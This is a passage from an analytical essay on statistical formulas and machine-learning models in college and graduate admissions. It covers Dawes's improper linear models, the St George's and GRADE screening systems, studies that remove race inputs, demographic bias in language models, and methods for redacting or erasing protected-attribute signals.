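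Colleges also never learn how rejected applicants would have done. Kuncel and colleagues expected that correcting for this would widen the formulas' lead. That is plausible if selection narrowed the range of both sets of predictions equally. But when a committee's own ratings decided who got in, the admitted students all have fairly high ratings, so the ratings will predict differences among them poorly even if they separated good applicants from bad ones.

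### Why formulas tend to win

A formula gives two identical files the same score, but a tired reader may not. Readers also weigh the same fact differently from one applicant to the next. Kuncel and colleagues conclude from earlier research that these adjustments are typically mistakes, though they would improve readers' predictions if made for good reasons.

People are much better at noticing and describing relevant facts than at combining them. In one study Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

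Readers have difficulty partly because they rarely know how the facts are distributed among applicants. Dawes compares an applicant who has a Graduate Record Examination score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Plausible applicants had scores between 500 and 800 and averages between 3.0 and 4.0. The first applicant's lead is therefore 23% of the range of test scores, and the second's is 40% of the range of grades. A formula can make this conversion for every pair of applicants, which few readers could do in their heads.

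Formulas also consistently use base rates, which are how common outcomes are overall. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 students at a college graduate. A worrying remark in a teacher's letter appears in the files of half of the 50 who will drop out and a tenth of the 950 who will graduate. Of the 120 students with the remark, 95 will graduate and only 25, or 21%, will drop out. A reader who finds the remark alarming may predict failure for all 120. A formula fitted to past students' results would weight the remark only as much as those results justified.

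### Why crude weights do well

An "improper" linear model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimized to predict the outcome. The simplest useful version puts every attribute on a common scale, orients each so that higher is better, and adds them up with equal weights. Dawes compared this method with human judges, with formulas that copied the judges, and with weights fitted to outcomes and then tested on new cases.

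| Prediction | Judges | Copy of the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Adding several weak signals helps because their separate errors partly cancel. If *M* attributes each have a correlation of *r* with the outcome and *c* with one another, the correlation between their equally weighted sum and the outcome is

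*Mr* / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*c*)

If three attributes each correlate with the outcome at *r* = 0.30 and with one another at *c* = 0.20, the sum of their standardized scores correlates with the outcome at 0.44. The designer's important choices are which attributes to include and whether a higher value of each is better or worse. After that, moderate changes in the weights make little difference to the ranking.

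Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones, because in a small sample they partly reflect chance. Dawes suggests that fitting needs at least 15 or 20 cases per attribute. Equal weights did better in the Illinois data, which had 90 students and ten attributes. Fitted weights did clearly better in the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 scores.

In every row, the formula that imitated the judges did worse than the other two, so the evidence for formulas only weakly supports imitation models. A college that only wanted to predict grades or faculty ratings would do better to add up a few sensible attributes, or fit a formula to the outcome, than to copy its committee.

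### The rare decisive fact

Critics of formulas reply that a person can notice something decisive that no formula includes. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the movies tonight when he has just broken his leg. An admissions reader might learn from an essay that an applicant's grades fell sharply in the term when he was nursing a dying parent. A formula that uses only the grade average would count that term in full.

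The objection is correct about such cases, but it supports human judgment in general only if readers recognize them reliably. Researchers can test this by fitting one weighted sum to a judge's predictions and another to the outcomes, then checking whether the two sets of errors are correlated. They would be if judges were catching decisive facts. Kuncel and colleagues cite a review that typically found a correlation at or near zero. This is weaker evidence against readers of college files than it seems, because a judge who sees only a short list of numbers, as the clinicians in Goldberg's study did, has no chance to notice a fact like a broken leg.

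Exceptions also have a drawback that is easy to overlook. If a college admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Dawes adds that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although to his knowledge no clinician had ever outperformed it. A formula's worst mistakes are memorable because they are often ones any sensible person would have avoided, while people's mistakes are harder to notice because each one came with a reason.

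A related objection is that some information requires a person to gather it, for example by interviewing an applicant or judging whether a teacher's praise is sincere. Dawes largely agrees, as do Kuncel and colleagues, and they would have experts collect the information and a formula combine it. Harvard's readers already turned letters and essays into ratings, which a formula could have added up. The ratings would lose some of what a reader learned, but the Hodgkin's study suggests that the formula may still make better use of what remains.

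### What would a correct admission be?

The studies above measure accuracy against grades, degrees or supervisors' opinions, but a selective college has many aims. Nobody has combined these aims into one number, and some, such as educating future leaders, can't be measured for decades. Dawes acknowledges that a graduate department might care about "professional self-actualization" but has no precise definition of it and would have to wait at least 20 years after graduation to observe it.

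One of his two replies is that people predict near outcomes worse than formulas do, and nothing suggests they predict distant ones better. This is reasonable, but it assumes that everyone agrees on the outcome and only has to wait for it to happen.

The other is that a college can write a formula without measuring any outcome, if it can name the qualities it values. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a new handgun bullet, and critics feared it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, and sparing bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. The resulting choice did better on all three aims than the bullet then in use, and the city council accepted it.

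A college could follow the same procedure, but it would be stating its values rather than making a prediction, so the result would be neither accurate nor inaccurate. Colleges also face a difficulty that Denver did not, because an applicant's value can depend on who else gets in, as in Justice Powell's example of applicants A and B. Dawes assumes otherwise by treating admissions as ranking applicants and taking the best. A formula could include the composition of the class, but only if the college could say in advance how much each kind of variety was worth.

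The missing outcome makes it equally hard to show that committees choose well. Admitted students often succeed partly because the program helps them, and admissions officers may mistake that success for proof of good judgment in admissions.

### Models that read the file

The old formulas needed a person to turn each file into numbers. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can read the essay about the dying parent even though nobody made an entry for that event. But it is still mechanical in Grove and Meehl's sense because, with its parameters fixed and any randomness in its output switched off, it applies the same function to every file.

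In the older studies, people usually varied an attribute's importance from file to file and were also inconsistent, while a simple weighted sum did neither. A neural network can vary an attribute's effect with the rest of the file and still give the same answer every time it sees the same file. The older evidence against human adjustments therefore doesn't show that a network's adjustments would be mistakes. The network's consistency doesn't show that they would be right either, since it can repeat a bad adjustment as reliably as a good one.

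Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of medical experts, outscored physicians in recent tests. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that it decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard simulated cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

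The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that in an earlier version of the test, 21 doctors solved only 19.9% of the hard cases, but Microsoft had barred them from using search engines, textbooks or colleagues. This put them at a disadvantage, because a model stores much of what it learned from its training text in its parameters. In the 2026 study, physicians without references scored 22%, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), so access to references accounts for about 14 points and leaves a gap of 47 points between them and the model. Hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or teams, and neither took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the test was also a simulation and did not establish whether patients would fare better.

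The physicians and the system chose their own questions and tests, so they could end up with different evidence about the same patient. By the standard of the older studies, this is not a pure test of combining information, and the system may have won partly by asking better questions. But the software both gathered and combined the information, at least with simulated patients, which weakens the claim that only people can gather what a formula needs.

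The result is hard to transfer to admissions because each medical case had an established diagnosis to check the answers against, and a college has no equivalent for its applicants. A college could test whether a language model predicts grades better than its admissions readers do, or whether the model's decisions match theirs, but neither test would show whether the readers had admitted the right people.

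### Accuracy and lawfulness

Accuracy matters to a college deciding whether holistic review is worth its cost. For predicting grades, the evidence favors a formula, which also costs far less than a committee of forty. A college that keeps its readers needs another reason to do so, such as building a varied class or giving each applicant a personal hearing.

A weight's accuracy does not determine whether it is lawful. If adding race to a model improved its predictions of college grades, the college still could not use that weight, because the 2023 ruling contains no exception for useful predictions. Extra credit for applications that arrive on a Tuesday would be lawful, but it would not improve the predictions.

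Whether a formula is accurate and whether it is legal are separate questions. Kuncel and colleagues note that organizations concerned with equal-opportunity rules use fixed weights to avoid accusations of treating people differently. Fixed weights on test scores and interviews help an employer show that it applied one standard to everyone. Michigan's fixed 20 points, however, treated applicants differently by race, and the Supreme Court struck them down without asking how well the index predicted anything.

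## Does a model trained on reviewers' decisions copy their weights?

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first round of admissions screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had about 2,500 applicants a year and rejected three-quarters of them based on the written application. About 70% of those it interviewed received an offer, so most of the selection happened before the interview. Franglen studied how he and his fellow assessors chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate those choices. He hoped the program would also remove inconsistencies between assessors.

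He adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's results had a 90 to 95% correlation with the panel's gradings, according to *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found that the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name and deducted an average of three points from women. As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex.

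Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias already in the system. They were probably right, but the agreement between the program and the panel does not prove it. Suppose an unprejudiced panel interviewed the same number of people and otherwise judged applicants exactly as the program did. It would interview the 60 applicants whom the program had wrongly excluded and turn away 60 whom the program had selected. The panel and the program would still agree on 1,880 of 2,000 applicants, or 94%.

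There is better evidence that the panel shared the bias. When colleagues questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that he had derived them from data on earlier admissions. Chris McManus and Peter Richards also followed 1,300 people who applied to medical school in 1981. They found that British applicants with non-European surnames were less likely to get a place, and that their academic records did not explain the gap.

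Franglen was doing a kind of policy capturing by hand, and it produced a written rule. The rule gave the commission concrete evidence, which it could hardly have got from the assessors' private judgments. The makeup of the student body would not have revealed the penalty, because about 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school.

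### What changed when the model lost race, sex and income

Modern imitation models learn their rules automatically. Lee and colleagues trained decision trees on a selective American university's decisions and tested the model on 2,650 applications, 309 of which the university had admitted. The university had used test scores to sort applications into three pools for reading, and the top pool held 1,509 of the 2,650. The researchers formed a pool of the same size from the applications their model rated most likely to be admitted. This pool contained 91.9% of the admitted students, compared with 82.5% for the test-score pool and about 57% expected for a random pool of that size.

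The model had access to race, sex and other sensitive attributes. The researchers then ran an ablation, retraining the model without certain inputs to see what changed. In the table, URM stands for underrepresented minority.

| | All applicants | Test-score pool | Model's pool | Model's pool without sensitive attributes | Admitted students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of admitted students found | – | 82.5% | 91.9% | 87.1% | – |
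| URM | 14.6% | 8.7% | 22.9% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
| Female | 29.2% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 31.5% | 45.3% |
| Children of alumni | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.1% |

These shares imply that the full model put about 89% of all URM applicants in its top pool. Without the sensitive attributes, it put about 57% of them there, the same share as for applicants in general. Both versions put roughly 95% of alumni's children in the top pool. The researchers had kept alumni ties in the data.

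Lee and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and URM status together with sex, gender identity, family income, parents' education, first-generation status, religious preference, age, citizenship and geographical region, so the fall in the URM share does not measure the weight of race alone. Any of these variables might have been helping URM applicants, and women's share fell by about as much. Lee and other researchers later tested removing race alone. The first experiment does show that the model had relied on at least one of the removed variables, because removing them made its predictions worse and changed its pool.

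The result may also depend on the type of model. A decision tree usually tests one entry in the file at a time, so it can easily use an entry that records URM status directly, but it needs many more tests to recover the same information from hundreds of entries that are each only weakly related to it. A neural network combines entries before it scores them and might recover more, so the 14.6% is a poor guide to what a network would do with the same data.

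### GRADE and its zero weights

From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model trained to imitate its reviewers in PhD admissions. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes how the model was trained on 1,467 applications from the previous four years and run on 588 new ones. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 5, as a faculty reviewer would, and listed the strongest and weakest parts of the file. Reviewers read the middling files in full and only checked the others. The developers estimated that this cut reviewing time by 74%.

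GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly, only slightly better than the 84.4% that rejecting everyone would have achieved. The model was much more useful for identifying clear rejections, and it could pick out about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. Its score was within 0.2 points of a reviewer's on 40% of files, while two reviewers came that close to each other on 50.3%.

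GRADE used logistic regression, so its developers could read its weights. Only 58 of its 427 input features had any weight. High undergraduate grades helped, as did the past success of applicants from the same university. A high verbal test score helped only if the quantitative score was also high. Words like "best" and "research" in recommendation letters predicted admission, while "good" and "class" predicted rejection.

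The developers also tried giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin, and all three received a weight of zero. They concluded that the department's decisions were "based on academic merit". This conclusion is too strong because of how they trained the model.

To keep the model simple, they added a penalty to its prediction error, equal to a number λ multiplied by the total size of all the weights. Consider an entry that is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. Under this penalty, training leaves the entry's weight at exactly zero whenever

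|members admitted − members the rest of the model expected to be admitted| ≤ λ

Suppose λ is 4 and the group has 40 applicants. From their grades, scores and letters, the model predicts that the committee will admit six, but it admits three. The difference of 3 is less than λ, so the group gets a weight of zero even though its members got in at half the predicted rate. A zero means that the evidence was too weak to justify another nonzero weight. The method is most likely to miss a preference when the group is small.

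A proxy can also hide a difference by sex or race. GRADE scored each university by how often the committee had admitted its graduates. Inside Higher Ed reports critics' concern that the model undervalued women's colleges and historically Black universities. If the committee had rejected more of their graduates, the university scores would already lower those applicants' predicted chances, and adding sex or race to the model would change its predictions little.

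According to Texas Standard, the department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, but few people outside had heard of it until its creators gave a talk at the University of Maryland late that year. A spokesperson for the department's university said that changes in data and software had made the system too difficult to maintain. The department also gave another reason in a tweet quoted by the AI Incident Database, saying it was aware of "the potential to encode bias" in such systems. Steve Rolston, chair of physics at Maryland, objected that the model had built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. Manish Raghavan, who researched algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody appeared to have compared GRADE's scores across demographic groups. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether GRADE copied bias from the committee.

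### Copying the average reviewer

GRADE reduced recommendation letters to word counts and compressed those into 50 numbers. Neural language models can take the text itself as input. For *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), Lira, Gardner and colleagues collected ratings of 3,131 short essays about activities or jobs. Raters marked which of seven qualities each essay showed, including leadership, perseverance and "prosocial purpose" (wanting to help others). Five trained research assistants and 36 admissions officers rated the essays, with two officers per essay.

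The researchers started from RoBERTa, a neural network that had learned general patterns of English by predicting missing words in books and Wikipedia, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tuned a separate model for each quality and each type of rater, adjusting the network's parameters to predict the human ratings.

The models' scores correlated on average at 0.60 with the officers' ratings, while two officers' ratings of the same essay correlated at only 0.28. Lapses and personal quirks largely cancel out, as they do in the averaged ratings of Goldberg's clinicians, so the model learns the part of the ratings that the officers share. If officers are equally reliable, a perfect copy of that shared part would correlate at √0.28, or about 0.53, with one officer's ratings and at about 0.66 with the average of two. The reported 0.60 lies between these values, so its exact size may depend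 on how the researchers combined the ratings. The models also matched people best on the qualities that people rated most consistently.

Averaging across readers can erase real attribute weights along with the noise. Suppose half of a college's readers add 10 points for applicants from rural schools and the other half subtract 10. If files go to readers at random, a model trained on all the ratings will give rural schools a weight of zero, which matches no reader. But if every reader subtracts 2 points, the model will also subtract 2.

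Lira and colleagues' models scored women's essays about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on prosocial purpose, which both sets of raters also found more often in women's essays. The models and the raters otherwise showed little difference between demographic groups. The gap does not necessarily mean that the models put weight on sex, because women may have written more about helping people. To find out, the researchers would have had to change the signs of the writer's sex while keeping the descriptions of helping people the same.

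The models also made mistakes no officer would make. One scored the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" extremely high for prosocial purpose. The model had evidently learned that mentions of donations and children's shelters go with high ratings, and that association is enough to match the raters on ordinary essays.

A model fitted to reviewers' ratings can miss a factor that the reviewers weigh. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had a language model grade essays for a public policy master's program on seven dimensions, such as grammar, clarity and leadership. They then fitted weights for these dimensions to five admissions officers' ratings, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings. The officers also guessed whether AI had written each essay, and they gave markedly low ratings to those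 they thought very likely to be AI-written. The fitted score was also lower for those essays, but by less. None of the seven dimensions recorded the officers' suspicion, so the score could reproduce only the part of the penalty that went with lower grades on those dimensions.

### Preferences from pretraining

A college could also ask a general-purpose language model to read applications without training it on the college's own decisions. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models this way in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*. They invented 30,000 applicants with realistic combinations of income, grades and activities, and told each model to act as a committee member at one of 60 real colleges.

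All four models favored disadvantaged applicants. When the prompt gave only a range for the college's acceptance rate, eligibility for an application fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87, after adjustment for academic performance and other attributes. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise a 10% chance of admission to about 31%. First-generation students had a similar advantage. A poorer zip code slightly lowered the odds, so the models seem to have responded mainly to explicit labels of disadvantage.

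The size of the preference depended on the instructions. Stating the college's exact acceptance rate strengthened the fee-waiver preference in two models and weakened it in another. Requiring a short explanation generally reduced the preference for disadvantaged applicants without reversing it. Llama rejected nearly everyone when it had to answer in one word, but admitted a plausible number of applicants when it had to give reasons. A college that used such a model would need to audit the prompt as well as the parameters.

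The researchers gave the models no past admissions decisions, so these preferences must come from pretraining or from the general training that developers add afterward. The preferences also differ between experiments. *FairCoder* (2025), which used programming tasks to test language models for bias, found that the models favored college applicants with richer and better-educated parents. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which even the direction of a bias changed between versions of a model.

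An applicant's sex can also affect a model's decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of university applications that differed only in the applicant's sex. It favored the female version by about four decisions in a hundred. In one pair, Christopher Taylor had perfect grades and a mediocre test score. The model rejected him, calling the score "a significant hurdle", but reached a different decision when the application used female pronouns.

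Fine-tuning on a college's decisions would start from preferences like these and might not fully remove them. The finished model's weight on an attribute could therefore have arisen in several ways, as these invented examples show. The numbers are points given for the same attribute.

| What happened | Reviewers | Language model before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 6 each | 0 | 6 |
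| Averaging | +10 for half, −10 for half | 0 | 0 |
| Adding a weight from pretraining | 0 each | 5 | 2 |

An auditor cannot tell from the finished model alone whether a weight was copied from the reviewers or left over from pretraining. If the model can already score files before fine-tuning, the auditor can run the same counterfactual audit before and after, changing one attribute in otherwise identical files. The auditor also needs an estimate of the reviewers' own weights, which is harder to get than either audit result. Training on better decisions would help a college with a copied preference, but a weight left over from pretraining could remain even if the reviewers had been completely fair.

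### When copying should fail

If a model's training data omit something reviewers considered, the model can learn weights that no reviewer used. Leaving Harvard's personal rating out of the analysis carried the same risk. Suppose a college's readers ignore race but add 10 points for a very strong recommendation, which 43% of white applicants and 37% of Asian American applicants have, as in part of Harvard's pool. If the training data include race but omit the letters, and nothing else in the file predicts their strength, an accurate model will score every Asian American applicant 0.6 points lower than an otherwise identical white applicant.

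GRADE had no information about publications, awards or who wrote the letters, and its largest errors were low scores for applicants reviewers rated as middling. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a trial in which officers at a selective university saw model scores, and notes that the officers also weighed institutional priorities that the model did not capture.

Such weights are hard to trace even when the official rule is simple. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, trained a model on about 19,500 applicants to a university's school of science. The school chose students for direct admission by grades and test scores, or by grades and preparation in mathematics if they withheld their scores. The researchers scrambled one entry at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Among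 applicants who had to submit scores, scrambling the entry for "female" worsened the predictions nearly as much as scrambling grades did, although the rule did not include sex.

A missing input does not easily explain this, because the model had both grades and test scores. The method may be partly responsible. The model had separate inputs for "male" and "female", and scrambling only one of them creates applicants who are listed as both or neither. That can make predictions less accurate even if changing both inputs together would have no effect.

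Goals for the class as a whole cause a different problem. Lee and colleagues give the example of a cellist whose admission lowers the chances of the other cellists, because the orchestra needs other instruments too. If a college has room for one cellist and two equally good ones apply, it will admit one, but a model that scores files separately will give both the same score and recommend both or neither. Limited places make decisions harder to predict, as the title of *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) states. *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* reports that one medical school had no consistent cutoff score for inviting applicants in 2020, so even a model that reproduced every reviewer's score would have predicted some invitations wrongly.

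A model may also turn a temporary shortage of places into a lasting weight on an attribute. GRADE gave lower scores to applicants in artificial intelligence and machine learning because the department had many well-qualified applicants in those areas. The committee decided each year how many students it needed in each area, and could have dropped the disadvantage as soon as the faculty asked for more students in those areas. The disadvantage would have stayed in GRADE until someone retrained it on later decisions.

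Finally, the applicants may change. After the 2023 ruling, fewer people from underrepresented groups applied to one university's graduate computer science program, and the number of applicants who declined to report their race rose by 66%, according to *Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems*. The applicants who decline now may differ from those who declined in the training files, so any weight a model learned for that response may no longer make sense.

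Essays have changed even faster. Isley and colleagues examined 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 with software that detects AI-written text. The software flagged almost nobody before ChatGPT's release. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of all applicants and 69% of international applicants, although the program banned AI writing. The essays' grammar, style and clarity improved sharply, but their substance improved much less. A model trained on the 2020 decisions would keep rewarding polished prose after polish had become weak evidence about the writer.

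The program's officers reacted to the change. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for several hundred other facts about the applicant. With essay quality also held constant, the difference was 2.6 points. The comparison cannot rule out every other difference between applicants, but it is consistent with the low ratings officers gave essays they suspected were AI-written. A model trained on the 2020 files could not have learned this penalty, because those files contained almost no AI-written essays.

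## Does deleting the protected attribute remove its weight?

A college that wants a model to stop using race can delete the race entries from its old files and retrain the model. But the model may rebuild the preference from the rest of the file, as System C did with club membership. The first test on real admissions decisions, described earlier, could not settle this because the researchers had deleted race along with sex, income and several other attributes.

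René Kizilcec and Thorsten Joachims, who had worked on that test, later joined other researchers to delete only race. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) used 59,833 regular-decision applications that a selective, engineering-focused American university had received over four years. The researchers trained decision trees on the first three years of decisions and tested them on the 15,540 applications from 2022–23, the last cycle before the Supreme Court's ruling. The top pool was the fifth of applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission, whose files the admissions office would want to read first.

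| | URM | Low-income | First-generation | Actually admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% | 32% | 20% | 21% |
| Top pool, all inputs | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Top pool, without 12 race inputs | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Top pool, without intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
| Top pool, without 29 background inputs | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

With every input available, the model's top pool was 53% URM, close to the 51% among students the university had admitted. Without the race inputs, the URM share was 20%. The 29 background inputs in the last row include race, sex, family income, parents' education, citizenship and type of school.

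Removing the race inputs hardly changed the top pool's academic measures. Among applicants in the pool who submitted test scores, the average rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT.

### How much of the preference survived

These shares imply that the full model put about 65% of URM applicants and 11% of other applicants in its top pool. Without the race inputs, the figures were about 25% and 19%. Removing those inputs therefore closed about nine-tenths of the gap, so the proxies in these data did not rebuild most of the weight. As in the earlier test, a neural network might have recovered more than the decision trees did.

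The top pool was still slightly more URM than the applicants as a whole, but that doesn't prove a proxy effect. Reviewers may have valued a trait regardless of the applicant's race, such as being the first in the family to attend college, that URM applicants had more often. The URM share fell to 15% when the researchers removed the other background inputs too, so the remaining difference probably came through those inputs. A model could give points for a low income because reviewers valued it, or because it indicated race. Retraining with race included, as in the test for System C, could begin to distinguish these two reasons.

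If URM applicants' share of the top pool equaled their share of all applicants, that wouldn't rule out a proxy either. If they had weaker records on average by the college's other criteria, they would make up less than 16% of the top pool under a model without proxies, and a proxy could be raising their share to 16%.

Deleting an input also doesn't change the admissions decisions the model is trained on. Lee, Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that training on these decisions could arguably violate the 2023 ruling by carrying affirmative action forward. They therefore tried training the model to predict whether the university had admitted *or waitlisted* an applicant, since race may have mattered less for the waiting list. Only 21% of that combined group was URM. The main findings held, but the new target still reflects race. The published shares imply that about 12% of waitlisted applicants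 were URM, less than their share of all applicants, perhaps because the preference had moved some of them from the waiting list to admission. Combining the two outcomes hides that kind of preference, but not one that saved an applicant from rejection.

### Who is in the top pool by chance

The researchers also retrained each model 1,000 times, each time on a random resample of the same training files. They measured how consistently the retrained models treated an applicant by

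consistency = 1 − 2*M*₀*M*₁ / (*M*(*M* − 1))

where *M* is the number of models, *M*₁ is the number that put the applicant in the top pool, and *M*₀ is the number that did not. This is the chance that two models picked at random agree. The researchers called a result consistent at 0.95 or more, which requires about 97.5% of the models to agree.

| | Consistently in the top pool | Consistently outside it | Depends on the resample |
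|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 9% | 60% | 31% |
| Without race inputs | 5% | 53% | 42% |

Since the top pool holds 20% of applicants, more than half of its places went to people who could have missed out if the model had learned from a slightly different set of old files. Without the race inputs, the share rose to about three-quarters. Race had strongly predicted the old decisions, so removing it probably left more applicants with similar scores near the cutoff. Results for Black applicants instead became slightly more consistent, because more of them were reliably outside the top pool.

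This instability complicates any claim about one person. Even if deleting race would have changed a rejected applicant's result, retraining the original model on a resample of the data might have changed it too. Lee, Harvey and colleagues suggest that future work average the scores of many retrained models, which would reduce the instability.

### What essays and letters give away

That experiment left out recommendation letters and transcripts. *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing* (Lee, Thymes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an applicant's text could replace the deleted inputs. The study used 14,915 applications from the 2022–23 cycle at a selective university, removed 13 inputs about race and sex, and then added the personal essay, the answers to the university's own essay questions, the teachers' letters, or all three. One of the university's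 questions let applicants write about their identity. The top pool here was the highest-ranked tenth of the test files, or about 300 people.

| Inputs | Women in top pool | URM in top pool |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex entries, no text | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| No entries, no text | 45.8% | 16.1% |
| No entries, personal essay | 41.8% | 16.7% |
| No entries, university's essay questions | 41.5% | 20.7% |
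| No entries, teachers' letters | 57.5% | 14.7% |
| No entries, all text | 48.1% | 21.4% |

Adding all the text raised the URM share from 16.1% to 21.4%, a difference of about 16 people that could be due to chance. The test was too small to rule out a moderate proxy effect, but the share stayed far below the original 64.2%.

For sex, by contrast, women's share with the letters rose well above its level in the model that had the sex entry, presumably because letters contain "he" and "she". A proxy can therefore push a group's share past its level before the attribute was deleted.

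The researchers represented each text by its word counts and by 20 broad topics, which discards word order and most of the meaning. A neural language model could connect mentions of a grandmother's village, a language spoken at home and a church choir, and might infer race much better. So the result offers little reassurance to a college that plans to have a language model read the essays.

Even simple methods can infer much about applicants' backgrounds from their essays. When Alvero and colleagues predicted applicants' sex from a single essay, their best model was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 58% for always guessing the more common sex. It could tell whether family income was above or below the median up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that only counted words did nearly as well. Women used "softball" about 41 times as often as men, and applicants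 from poorer families used "undocumented" 6.5 times as often as those from richer ones. Every applicant in the study identified as Latinx, so the study doesn't measure how well essays predict race.

A guess of sex that is correct for 80% of men and 80% of women could preserve about 35% of a fixed bonus for sex, according to the proxy calculation behind System C. Several essays together would probably allow a more accurate guess and preserve more of the bonus.

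Essays can also reveal family income better than test scores do. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, analyzed the essays of about 60,000 applicants to the University of California. Essay topics accounted for 16% of the variation in reported income, and SAT scores for 12%. One of the 70 topics identified by their software was China, which could easily signal ethnicity. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Letters of Recommendation by High School Counselors in Selective College Admissions*, found that counselors' letters also differ in length and topics by race and social class.

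### Redacting the text

A college could edit the text before the model reads it. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), Alexander, Pal and colleagues tried this on 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology residency program. They replaced names with placeholders and changed every explicitly male word to its female counterpart, so that "he" became "she" and "fraternity" became "sorority". They then trained language models to guess each applicant's sex.

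Macro F1, which gives equal importance to both sexes and is 1 for perfect guesses, fell from 0.999 on the original letters to 0.577 on the edited ones. The researchers then masked words that had helped the model guess, such as "delightful" for women and "humble" for men, and the score fell to 0.55.

Alexander and colleagues call the remaining signal substantial, which seems too strong. Random guessing in the right proportions would score about 0.50. The model identified gender correctly in 63% of the edited letters, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always guessing "male" would have been right more often. One larger model's score dropped to 0.408 after the masking, the same score it would get by labeling everyone male. That drop may reflect failed training rather than the removal of every clue.

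Redaction removes particular words, but the remaining text may still carry the same information. It can also remove information a college wants. "Leadership" was among the words that made the model more likely to guess that an applicant was male, and masking it would hide mentions of leadership in every applicant's letters.

Software can instead look for protected words that a trained model relies on. *NLPGuard* (2024) describes such a system for a model that detects toxic comments. Words connected with protected attributes made up 23% of the model's most predictive words. The system cut this reliance by 60% without reducing accuracy.

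Race is harder to redact than sex because no short list of pronouns reveals it. And if software deleted every racial reference from the essay about slurs and the complaints procedure, the reader might no longer understand what the applicant had overcome, and she could lose credit that the law permits.

### Erasing a direction inside the network

Developers can also leave the text intact and edit what the network computes from it. At each stage, a network represents a file as a list of numbers, *h*, known as its activity. An engineer can average these lists for group members and for everyone else, and draw a line from one average to the other. If *u* is a step of length 1 along that line, the edit is

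*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

which removes the part of *h* that lies along the line. The two groups then have the same average activity on the files used to find the line. As a result, a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up the numbers with fixed weights, can do no better than guess which group those files belong to.

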